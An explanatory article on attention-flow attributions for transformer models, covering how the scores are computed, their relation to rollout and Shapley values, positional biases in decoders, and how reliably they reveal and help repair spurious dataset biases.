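# Finding and repairing dataset biases with attention-flow attributions, and how reliable this is

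## What would it mean to debug a dataset with attention flow?

Attention flow is a method for estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, presented it as a tool for visualising and debugging models, and researchers are still extending it, for instance in *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025). One proposed use is to debug the training data. If developers see from the scores that a model relies on something it should ignore, they can change its training examples and retrain it.

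### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in BERT-base, a widely used text model). In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as selecting positions, gathering information from them and writing it to the position it is updating. The head makes this selection by giving each position it reads from an attention weight between 0 and 1. The weights for each update add up to 1, and the head gathers information in those proportions.

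A layer has several parallel attention heads and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Both the heads and the feed-forward network add their results to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. This addition is called the residual connection, and it lets a position keep much of what it already held.

Transformer encoders let every position draw on the whole text, while decoders, which predict the next token, let each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. To classify a text, an encoder such as BERT adds a special classification token at the front that doesn't stand for any word. This token collects information from the other tokens layer by layer, and the classifier receives its final vector. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) explains that this vector must therefore contain all the necessary information from the input. Finding what influenced the classification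 thus means tracing what reached this vector.

Attention weights are harder to interpret in higher layers because, as Abnar and Zuidema point out, information from different tokens gets increasingly mixed. By the sixth layer, the vector at the position of "key" contains some information from every token in the sentence, so a large weight on that position no longer means a large weight on the word "key". Attention flow tries to trace the influence back to the original tokens.

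Attention flow produces an attribution, which is a score for each part of an input meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. For text, each token gets one score per prediction. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that some methods give the scores a sign, to separate tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down. Attention flow's scores have no sign because it treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes, which cannot be negative, and computes how much could pass from a token to the output. People usually view the scores as a heatmap, with stronger colour for higher scores, so a word that counted against the predicted label can look just like a word that counted for it.

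### Bias, cue and reliance

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier to tell birds from dogs on a deliberately biased dataset. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog on a bamboo forest. When they tested the classifier on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it sorted the empty backgrounds into "bird" and "dog" with 97 percent accuracy.

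The dataset bias here is that birds tend to appear with skies, which helps predict the label in the training data but should not decide it. The sky is the spurious cue, the input feature that carries the bias. Reliance is how much the output changes when only the cue changes. One could measure it by replacing the sky behind a bird with bamboo and recording how far the model's confidence in "bird" falls.

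A model trained on biased data does not necessarily rely on the bias. A model trained on those photographs could in principle have learned about beaks instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation. According to the same survey, a correlation counts as spurious only relative to a task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the sky would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. An attribution can therefore show at best that the background affected the prediction, and a person has to judge whether it should have.

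A spurious correlation can still be useful for prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the light, since the phase of the moon explains both, but the relationship is stable enough to predict with. Similarly, waterbirds do spend more time near water, so a larger and more careful sample of the world would preserve that correlation. But if one photographer had taken all the waterbird pictures in a dataset and signed every picture, such a sample would remove the correlation between the signature and waterbirds. A developer who wants to repair the data therefore needs to know which kind of correlation it contains. They can fix the signature problem with better sampling, but to remove the correlation with water they need a dataset that deliberately departs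 from nature.

### The 2022 claim

In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) extended attention flow from encoders to decoders and encoder-decoder models. They wrote in their conclusion that they had found the flow values very useful for "finding biases and fixing respective datasets". In the introduction, they proposed using a visualisation to reveal an unwanted bias, then adjusting the training method or the dataset.

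The experiments cover finding dataset biases but not fixing them. The main text doesn't describe the team altering a dataset or retraining a model, so the claim about fixing them rests on a remark about the team's own experience. This omission isn't evidence against the claim, since people often repair datasets without writing it up, but it leaves unclear what the scores contributed.

In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) use "debugging" to mean both uncovering the causes of errors and fixing or mitigating them, though some researchers use it only for the first step. Their worked example is a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues on a text classifier that was older and simpler than a transformer. Crowd workers looked at word scores for ten predictions and marked the words that should not have scored highly. The researchers then removed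 those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this three times, and the model generalised better after each round. The scores came from a different attribution method, LIME, so the experiment is not direct evidence about attention flow, but it is an example of "fixing respective datasets" in which researchers changed the data and tested the result.

For a flow score to lead to a repaired dataset in this way, five things have to hold:

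1. The score reflects the model's reliance.
2. It points to a cue that people would not otherwise have noticed.
3. The cue is a cause of the output.
4. The cue's influence comes from the training data.
5. Changing the data removes that influence without creating a new fault.

A method can work fairly well at every step and still fail most of the time, because the probabilities of success at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five steps succeeds four times in five when the ones before it succeed. Then the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about one time in three.

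If a token's score does not reflect how much the model relies on it, all later debugging will focus on the wrong token. Metzger and colleagues themselves regard attention flow as the largest factor in a transformer's prediction, but not the only one. The calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks, so a token with a small flow could still have a large effect through them.

A repair can succeed even when the requirement about noticing isn't met. A developer might already suspect the blue skies, see them highlighted on a heatmap, and collect photos of birds in hedges. This improves the dataset, but it doesn't support the claim about *finding* biases, because the developer found the bias and the heatmap only confirmed it. This seems to be a common pattern. According to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), explanations computed after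 training have often worked for spurious signals that people suspected beforehand, but seem to struggle with unexpected ones.

A heatmap highlights a token, but a person has to infer what cue the model is using. Suppose the exclamation mark at the end of a restaurant review gets a high score, and the model does rely on that token in that review. The model might be responding to exclamation marks in general, to whatever token comes last, or to exclamation marks only after certain words. A developer who strips all exclamation marks from the data is assuming the first explanation. If one of the others is correct, they will have edited thousands of examples for little or no benefit.

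A genuine cause can also originate outside the dataset being debugged. Most text classifiers start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large general collection of text. They are then fine-tuned, which means trained again, more briefly, on labelled examples for the task. The developer can normally fix only this small labelled dataset. If the influence came from the pretraining text, a developer who searches the labelled examples for the cause will find nothing or, worse, blame examples that had no part in it.

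Finally, the edit has to improve the model. Removing images of birds against the sky might leave mostly birds in cages, and the bars would then predict the label as well as the sky did. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn of "local decision pitfalls", where corrections that each improve an individual prediction together make the model worse overall. Ruling this out requires retraining the model and testing it for more than the original problem.

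### Four things that look alike in a heatmap

A strongly coloured token does not by itself show that the model learned a bias from its training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that attributions for inputs unlike a model's training data can resemble those from a model trained on such inputs, and they cautioned that "debugging solely based on visual inspection might be misleading". At least four origins can produce the same suspicious-looking map.

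The 2022 claim holds only if the pattern comes from a bias in the training data. In 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts that researchers use for topic classification, some punctuation marks appear more often under one topic because of how its contributors happened to write. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe models using those marks as clues to the topic. If such a bias is the cause, the same model trained on posts without this quirk should stop relying on the punctuation.

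A bias inherited from pretraining may not behave that way. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that such biases can persist through fine-tuning even when the fine-tuning dataset does not contain them. For language models, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the fine-tuning datasets of two models and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. These biases are faults of reasoning rather than spurious cues in a labelled dataset, so the finding applies to classifiers only by analogy.

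The evidence closer to classifiers points somewhat the other way. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found that intervening on a pretrained language model before fine-tuning did very little to lower bias in the resulting classifiers, but even slight changes to how often things occurred together in the fine-tuning data had a significant effect. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agree that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but found that fairly minor changes to the fine-tuning set could correct it, often with negligible loss of performance. Editing the fine-tuning data can therefore correct a bias inherited from pretraining, so a successful repair does not show where the bias came from.

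Some patterns come from the architecture and have little to do with any particular dataset. The best-known is the attention sink, in which many transformers put a great deal of attention on the first position, whatever token is there. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the marker that opens the sequence. They argue that this is useful because it stops information from different tokens from mixing too much. In one head they examined, the opening marker had the smallest vector in the text, so heavy attention to it changed very little. Attention flow takes its capacities from the attention weights and does not account for the size of the vectors they transmit, so such a token can score highly while contributing almost nothing.

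Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show how easily one could mistake an attention sink for an effect of the word at that position. They ran GPT-2 on 300 short inputs drawn from sentiment data, maths problems and program code. On average, positions in the second half of an input gave 0.563 of their attention to the first position. When they blanked out the first token's vector and left only its position information, the figure was 0.561. When they kept the token but gave it the position code of the second place, the figure dropped to 0.017. Training does produce the sink, and Barbero and colleagues found that choices such as the length of the training texts affect its strength, but searching the dataset for examples with a suspicious first word would be a waste of time.

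The remaining possibility is an artefact of the attribution method, a pattern that the scoring procedure itself adds. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, isolated this effect by using data with nothing to learn. They generated random strings (of full stops and commas, in one version), attached random labels, and trained two BERT-type models, which performed at chance level. There was no reason for any position to score higher than another, but all six attribution methods they tried systematically scored some positions higher, and the pattern differed between methods. On a scale from 0 (no preference for any position) to 1 (the maximum), simple gradient scores, which measure how sensitive the output is to each token, reached 0.66 for the newer model on the full stops and commas. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate gradient method, reached 0.16 on the same models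 and strings, so the difference has to come from the methods.

Attention flow was not among the six, but it also has a known slant. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a decoder, where later tokens are hidden from earlier positions, flow scores will favour the start of the text unless one corrects for this. The attention sink also raises the first token's score, so in a decoder that token can score highly for two reasons unrelated to any flaw in the data. Metzger and colleagues saw a strong first-token pattern in a dialogue model, and they add in an appendix that it "does not directly translate into a bias in the model".

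## How is an attention-flow score computed?

An attention-flow score depends only on the attention weights a transformer produces while processing one input. The method treats these weights as the capacities of pipes in a network.

### From attention weights to a network

For a single prediction, Abnar and Zuidema proceed as follows:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights of all the heads. This gives one matrix W per layer, in which each row lists the weights that one position gives to the positions it reads from. Every row adds up to 1.
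2. Mix in the residual connection by computing A = 0.5W + 0.5I. Here I is the identity matrix, in which each position gives weight 1 to itself and 0 to all others.
3. Build a layered graph, with one column of nodes for the input tokens and another column for each layer. An edge joins two positions in neighbouring columns if the higher one reads from the lower one, and the entry of A for that pair is the edge's capacity.
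4. For each input token, find the maximum flow from its node to the output's node. This number is the token's score.

Averaging in step 1 treats all heads as equally informative. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an equal mixture of the heads, which is reasonable if they behave similarly. But if one head out of 12 assigns a token a weight of 1 and the other 11 assign it 0, the average is only about 0.08. Metzger and colleagues also build networks from one head at a time, which avoids this dilution. They caution that each head's input depends on all the heads in the layers below, so head 3 in one layer may be unrelated to head 3 in the next.

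The halves in step 2 come from rescaling. A layer adds the attention result to the incoming vectors V, which gives V + WV = (W + I)V. Each row of W + I adds up to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide the matrix by 2. This assumes that each layer keeps exactly half of what it held, but nobody has measured that, and the true share can differ from layer to layer.

For a 100-token text and a 12-layer model, the graph in step 3 has 1,300 nodes and 120,000 edges. In a classifier, the output node is the classification token's node in the last column. For encoder-decoder models, Metzger and colleagues connect the encoder's last column to every layer of the decoder.

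In step 4, no edge can carry more flow than its capacity, and every node between the two ends must pass on exactly as much as it receives. A standard algorithm finds a route with spare capacity, sends as much flow along it as the edge with the least spare capacity allows, and repeats this, rerouting earlier flow where that makes room. The flow is at its maximum when no such route is left.

Some versions change these steps. Metzger and colleagues treat the residual step as optional, and *Generalized Attention Flow* defines its capacities without it. Two programs that compute "attention flow" can therefore give different scores for the same model and sentence.

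### Rollout and flow on a small network

Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention flow together with a simpler method, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. Erel and colleagues interpret this multiplication as a random walk that starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time. The probability of moving to a given position is its attention weight, and a token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token.

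A network with two input tokens, A and B, shows how the methods differ. Two intermediate positions, x and y, lie between the tokens and the output. The output attends to x with weight 0.8 and to y with weight 0.2. Position x attends to A with weight 0.7 and to B with weight 0.3, while y attends only to B. The example omits residual connections for simplicity.

Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. A has a single path, through x, so its score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. B has two paths, one through x (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24) and one through y (1 × 0.2 = 0.2), so its score is 0.24 + 0.2 = 0.44.

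A path can carry only as much flow as its narrowest edge allows. A can send 0.7, because its edge to x has a capacity of 0.7 and the edge from x to the output has a capacity of 0.8. B can send 0.3 through x and 0.2 through y, a total of 0.5. The two scores are calculated separately, with the network's full capacity available each time, so they don't have to add up to 1.

Rollout thus treats an attention weight as a proportion, while flow treats it as an upper limit. Suppose the output attended to x with 0.9 and to y with 0.1. A's rollout score would rise from 0.56 to 0.63, but its flow would stay at 0.7 because the edge from A to x would still limit it. A model can therefore shift its attention considerably without changing a token's flow score.

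A token's flow is never lower than its rollout score, because the attention weights, used as capacities, always allow at least the amount that rollout assigns to the token. Abnar and Zuidema observed that flow spreads scores over a group of highly attended tokens, whereas rollout picks out individual tokens more sharply. They considered this an advantage of flow because both methods make many simplifications. But similar scores across many tokens make it harder to find a single suspicious word in a heatmap.

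Flow also takes far more computation than rollout. With d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the complexity as O(d·n²) for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for flow. Doubling the length of a text therefore multiplies the work by about 4 for rollout and 16 for flow. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) timed both methods on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Scoring all the tokens of a prompt took about 0.1 milliseconds with rollout and about 73 seconds with flow. To save time, Metzger and colleagues suggest skipping or merging layers, or combining the pieces of a word into one node.

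### Are flow scores Shapley values?

Some researchers have defended attention flow with an argument based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the payoff of a joint effort among the players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join. This is the only division that distributes the whole payoff, pays equal contributors equally, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and, when two games are combined, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games.

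Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flows are Shapley values and that raw attention weights and rollout scores are not. They treat tokens in the same layer as players in a game. They run the maximum-flow algorithm once, on the whole network, and define a group's payoff as the total flow that passes through its members. Tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one token removes its own flow without changing the others'. Each token therefore adds the same amount to the payoff regardless of the order in which tokens join the group, and this amount is its Shapley value.

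Metzger and colleagues object that tokens with no direct connection can still compete for capacity downstream. In the small network, A and B both need the 0.8 edge from x to the output. Recalculating the maximum flow for each group of tokens gives 0.7 for A alone, 0.5 for B alone, and 1.0 for the two together. A therefore adds 0.7 if it joins first but only 0.5 if it joins after B, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. B adds 0.5 or 0.3, so its Shapley value is 0.4. These Shapley values differ from the separate flow scores of 0.7 and 0.5.

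If Ethayarajh and Jurafsky don't recalculate the flow, the order never matters, but their scores depend on which maximum flow the algorithm returns. In the small network, the joint maximum is always 1.0, but A's share of it can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, with B supplying the rest. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht showed in *Generalized Attention Flow* that this happens with real sentences too. They built each network twice, reversing every edge in the second version. The total flow was the same, but the token scores differed for every sentence they tried. Each maximum flow defines its own game with its own Shapley values, and nothing in the proof determines which flow to use.

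When there is a single output position, rollout's random walk delivers a total of 1 to the tokens without exceeding any capacity. No flow can deliver more, because the output's own weights add up to 1. The rollout scores of 0.56 and 0.44 are therefore the tokens' shares of a valid joint maximum flow. By the reasoning that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply to flow, they would also be Shapley values.

Metzger and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by computing a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did. A network can have several maximum flows, but they all have the same total, so each token's score is unique. Metzger and colleagues then define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' separate flows. A token therefore adds exactly its own flow to the payoff of any group it joins, which makes that flow its Shapley value.

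They rightly call this result trivial, because any list of numbers can be Shapley values if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' numbers. For example, if each word's score is its number of letters and a group's payoff is its total number of letters, the letter counts are Shapley values. In the small network, the payoff of A and B together, defined this way, would be 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, although the network can carry only 1.0.

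The choice of payoff also limits what a developer can learn from a Shapley value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend attention flow because they consider the Shapley conditions "axioms of faithful interpretation". But the conditions guarantee a fair division of flow and don't link flow to the prediction. Suppose the classifier in the small network ignores everything that A contributes. A's Shapley value is then 0 if the payoff is the model's probability for the predicted label, but still 0.6 if the payoff is joint flow.

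In a classifier with one output position, the joint total flow is exactly 1 for every input, so it cannot reflect the model's confidence. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take total flow to reflect confidence, though they acknowledge that it does not reflect whether the prediction is correct. Attention weights are never exactly zero between positions that can attend to each other, so every token in an encoder has some flow. The guarantee that a useless token scores zero therefore has little practical value.

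### A unique flow, and capacities that depend on the prediction

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the joint calculation and change it so that it has only one solution. Instead of maximising the total flow F alone, they maximise

F + μ · Σ [log f + log(u − f)],

where the sum runs over all edges, f is the flow on an edge, u is its capacity and μ is a small positive number. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as an edge gets close to empty or full, so this term, called a log barrier, pushes the flow away from both limits. Among all the ways of reaching nearly the same total, exactly one is best. As μ shrinks, the total approaches the true maximum.

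In the small network, A's share settles at about 0.58 and B's at about 0.42. The calculations so far give these results:

| Calculation | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Separate maximum flows | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| One joint maximum flow | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Joint flow with a log barrier | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values when each group's flow is recalculated | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

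The barrier improves the method by making the scores reproducible. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but the proof adds little because their payoff is again the sum of the tokens' flows in a single solution. The scores of 0.58 and 0.42 differ from the Shapley values of the game in which tokens compete for capacity. Computing these Shapley values exactly would take one maximum-flow calculation for every possible group of tokens, or about a million for a text of 20 tokens.

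With ordinary attention flow, the capacities are the same whichever label is being explained. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also propose two alternatives that use gradients, which changes what the scores mean. The gradient of an attention weight measures how much the model's output for a chosen label would change if that weight changed slightly.

- GF replaces each attention weight with its gradient.
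- AGF multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

Both set negative values to zero and then average over the heads.

Suppose two edges each have an attention weight of 0.6, but the output responds only to the first, with a gradient of 0.5. Plain attention flow gives both edges a capacity of 0.6. AGF multiplies each weight by its gradient, so the first edge gets 0.3 and the second gets 0. This could correct for attention sinks, which are positions that receive a lot of attention but barely affect the output. In the AGF paper's deletion tests, AGF generally did better than plain attention flow.

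Because AGF discards negative values, an edge that counts against the label gets no capacity, and a word that lowers the model's confidence can look as if it had no effect. Discarding these values before averaging across heads can also give capacity to an edge whose effects cancel. If an edge has a value of +0.4 in one head and −0.4 in another, the two effects cancel in the model, at least for small changes, but AGF sets the negative value to zero and gives the edge a capacity of 0.2.

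### Why early tokens gain flow in a decoder

Early tokens have more routes to the output in a decoder because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Consider a decoder with ten positions and at least two layers, in which every edge has a capacity of 0.1. The first token can send 0.1 to each of the ten positions in the first layer, and each of these can pass its share on to the last position, where the model makes its prediction, so the first token's flow is 1.0. The tenth token can send only to its own position, so its flow is 0.1. Jin and colleagues prove that, in general, if all edges have capacity c, the flow from position s to position t is c(t − s + 1).

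Real attention weights are unequal, but flow still favours earlier tokens. All flow that starts at position s must enter the output node through an edge from position s or later. The total capacity of these edges therefore limits the flow, and this limit can only fall or stay the same as s moves towards the end of the text. In one of the models that Jin and colleagues tested, a small Qwen3 model trained to follow instructions, the flow exactly equalled this limit, so each score was the sum of the last layer's attention from position s onwards. Across the three Qwen3 models in their main tests, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

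Rollout also favours early tokens, though for a different reason. The first position can attend only to itself, so a random walk that reaches it never leaves. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a decoder without residual connections, the probability of ending at the first token approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. Residual connections weaken this effect. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives broader profiles that are often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of a text than in the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, rollout with an adaptive residual share estimated the measured influence of each position with about 85 percent less average error than rollout with a fixed share.

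Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of positions that each position can see before applying either method to a decoder. Metzger and colleagues turned this into a condition they call positional independence, which requires that if every attention weight equals c, every token gets the score c, regardless of its position. They aim to meet this condition by dividing each flow by a number that depends on the positions involved.

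The divisor printed in the paper does not meet the paper's own condition. To predict token n, the decoder uses the vector at position n − 1, so with equal weights the flow from token m is c(n − m), and the right divisor would be n − m. The printed formula is 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens. This simplifies to 1 + O − n, which is the same for every source token. With ten tokens and a prediction of the tenth, the divisor is 1. The first token keeps a score of 9c and the ninth a score of c, so earlier tokens still get higher scores. The formula may be a misprint, and the code may compute something else.

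They also describe the bias as favouring tokens predicted later, because those have more incoming edges. This is true when tokens are destinations for flow, but a heatmap compares them as sources, where the bias favours earlier tokens.

In a real model, dividing by n − m would make the scores favour late tokens more strongly than the uncorrected scores favour early ones, although the correction suits a network with equal weights. With the residual connection included, a token's flow to the output is at most 1, because the output's weights add up to 1. The last token's flow is at least 0.5, because each position passes at least half of its capacity to itself. After division, a token 99 positions before the last one would score at most 0.01, while the last token would still score at least 0.5. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected scores, so their results do not show whether a better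 correction could make attention flow work in decoders.

### Information flow routes and later methods

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, still treat a language model as a network but don't calculate a maximum flow. They start from the final vector at the position where the model makes its prediction and examine everything the model added together to produce it. They keep the contributions whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, then repeat the step for each vector they kept. This produces a small graph of the routes that mattered most for that prediction.

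The method measures the importance of each contribution, which is a vector, by comparing it with the sum of all the contributions, y. Let the size of a vector be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The proximity of a contribution z to y is the size of y minus the size of z − y, or zero if this difference is negative. The importance of z is its proximity divided by the total of all the contributions' proximities.

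For example, suppose the contributions (4, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), which has size 4. Their differences from the sum have sizes 2, 5 and 3, so the proximities are 2, 0 and 1, and the importances are 2/3, 0 and 1/3. A contribution that works against the result gets no credit, as with GF and AGF.

This approach fixes two weaknesses of attention flow. It measures an attention head's contribution as the attention weight multiplied by the vector the head transmits, so heavy attention to a tiny vector contributes little. Its graph also includes the feed-forward networks, which attention flow leaves out. However, it applies the threshold to each edge separately, so a token that influences the prediction through many weak edges can disappear from the graph.

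Ferrando and Voita compare their method, information flow routes, with activation patching, in which researchers replace parts of a model's internal state with those from a contrasting input and see whether the prediction changes. Patching requires a suitable contrasting text and a new run of the model for each replacement. On one standard task, an automated patching method took 8 minutes to find the relevant parts of the model, while information flow routes took 5 seconds.

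The task was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The routes contained most of the attention heads that patching had already found, plus several that were active whatever the sentence, such as heads that attend to the previous token. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names, these general-purpose heads disappeared. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, also notes that the method tends to find more generic components than patching does. Someone looking for a bias would therefore probably still need a comparison text to separate the cue's route from the components that every sentence uses.

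*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) built the method into interactive software and tested it with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Its intended uses include finding the model components that amplify biases. Finding such a component would not by itself show which training examples were responsible.

In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) use an attention network to trace how information passes from a question through a model's written reasoning to its answer. Each token is a node, and the edge weights are attention weights averaged over layers and heads. They first calculate how much of each token's influence can reach the answer, then rescale the edges so that no flow is lost on routes that don't lead there. Finally, they send an equal amount of flow from every question token and record how much passes through each later token.

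One use of the scores is to decide which tokens should count most when training a model on problems with checkable answers. In that setting, the high-scoring tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks, mathematical operators and recurring variable names, while nouns and verbs tend to score low. Blocking the high-scoring tokens changed the answer more often than blocking random ones, so the scores capture something about the model's reasoning. But because every token of the question starts with the same amount of flow, the method is poorly suited to finding which input word swayed a prediction.

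Jin and colleagues' method, RIFT, scores each input token by its single best route. They treat an edge with capacity c as an electrical resistance of 1/c, add up the resistances along each route, and take the route with the lowest total. The token's score is 1 divided by that total. In the small network, A's route has a resistance of 1/0.7 + 1/0.8, or about 2.68, which gives a score of 0.37. B's better route goes through x and has a resistance of about 4.58, which gives a score of 0.22.

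Since every route has one edge per layer, a network with equal capacities gives all tokens the same score, and early tokens no longer gain from having more routes. In a model with 28 layers, the previous token has 28 possible routes to the output, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Finding the best route takes a few milliseconds per prompt, and its scores predicted the effects of replacing tokens much better than attention flow did. However, all other routes have no effect on the score. If y no longer attended to B at all, B would lose nearly half of its rollout score, but its RIFT score would stay at 0.22.

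## Does a high flow score show what the model relied on?

A high attention-flow score is evidence that the model relied on a token, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model and the task. Abnar and Zuidema first tested the method on a small model, where flow scores matched a direct measure of reliance fairly well. On ordinary text classifiers, flow usually does slightly better than raw attention weights but worse than several gradient-based methods.

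### What the attention weights leave out

Two models with the same attention weights get the same flow scores, even if they predict different things. Suppose a developer attaches two classifiers to one encoder. Both use the final vector of the classification token, but one predicts whether a restaurant review is positive and the other predicts the type of food. The encoder produces a single set of attention weights, so each word has one flow score for both tasks. If "delicious" decides the first prediction and "noodles" decides the second, the scores can't correctly show what both predictions relied on. The same problem applies to the labels of a single classifier, such as "positive" and "negative", because they also share one set of scores.

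Flow also leaves out the value projection, the matrix by which an attention head multiplies each vector it reads. This matrix can lengthen or shrink the vector. Chen and Nordling (2026) point out in *Explaining RhythmFormer* that rollout in effect treats the matrix as if it changed nothing, and flow does the same. Suppose two tokens start with vectors of equal length. The first has an attention weight of 0.6, but the projection shrinks its vector to a tenth of its length. The second has a weight of 0.2, and its vector keeps its full length. The first then contributes 0.06 and the second 0.2, so the second contributes more than three times as much with a third of the attention.

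One correction is to multiply each token's weight by the ratio of its vector's length after the projection to its length before. This helps, but a long vector can still have no effect on the output if it points in a direction the classifier doesn't use.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly that attention-only methods omit value projections and feed-forward networks, where much of a model's predictive power may lie. It cites earlier work in which transformers still performed surprisingly well after researchers replaced learned attention with fixed patterns that ignored the text. If all of a model's attention were fixed this way, the third word of every ten-word sentence would get the same flow score, whatever the word was.

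### The dispute over attention as explanation

When attention flow appeared, researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. They found that attention weights often differed from other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) also found that attention weights don't necessarily match the relative importance of the inputs.

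Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that imposing the alternative weights on finished models did not show that a model would learn them in training. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) notes a further problem from 2020, that people can manipulate attention without affecting predictions. A model could therefore show little attention to a name and still use it.

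Abnar and Zuidema agreed that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation, but thought attention could still offer meaningful interpretations. Their methods address one fault, the mixing of information from different tokens in higher layers. The methods can't settle the wider dispute over whether attention explains a model's output, because they add no information about how the model uses what it attends to.

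### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to read the start of a sentence and predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the model should use "key" and ignore "cabinets". This task is useful for testing attributions because people know in advance which word should decide the answer. The model was right 96 percent of the time.

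To measure reliance, they replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They call this test blank-out, though others call it leave-one-out. In each of 2,000 sentences, they ranked the tokens by blank-out and by attention, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They also compared the attention scores with input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector.

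They later repeated the gradient comparison on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, which they took already fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews (a dataset called SST-2). The average correlations were:

| Method | Verb model, blank-out, first layer | Verb model, blank-out, last layer | Verb model, gradients, last layer | DistilBERT, gradients, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
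| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

In the verb model's last layer, tracing attention back to the input raised the correlation with blank-out from 0.29 to about 0.7. But raw attention in the first layer already had a correlation of 0.69, so it ranked the words about as well as flow did after six layers. The correlation for raw attention fell to 0.10 in the second layer, though, so anyone using it would have had to know which layer to trust.

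One of the examples also shows how a high score can mislead. The model read "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, and correctly predicted a singular verb. Rollout and flow gave relatively high scores to both "article" and "systems". Changing "article" to "articles" flipped the prediction, so the model was using the subject, but a developer who saw only the scores might conclude that it was relying on the wrong noun. The plural "systems" may have pushed the model towards a plural verb. Flow scores can't show this because they have no sign.

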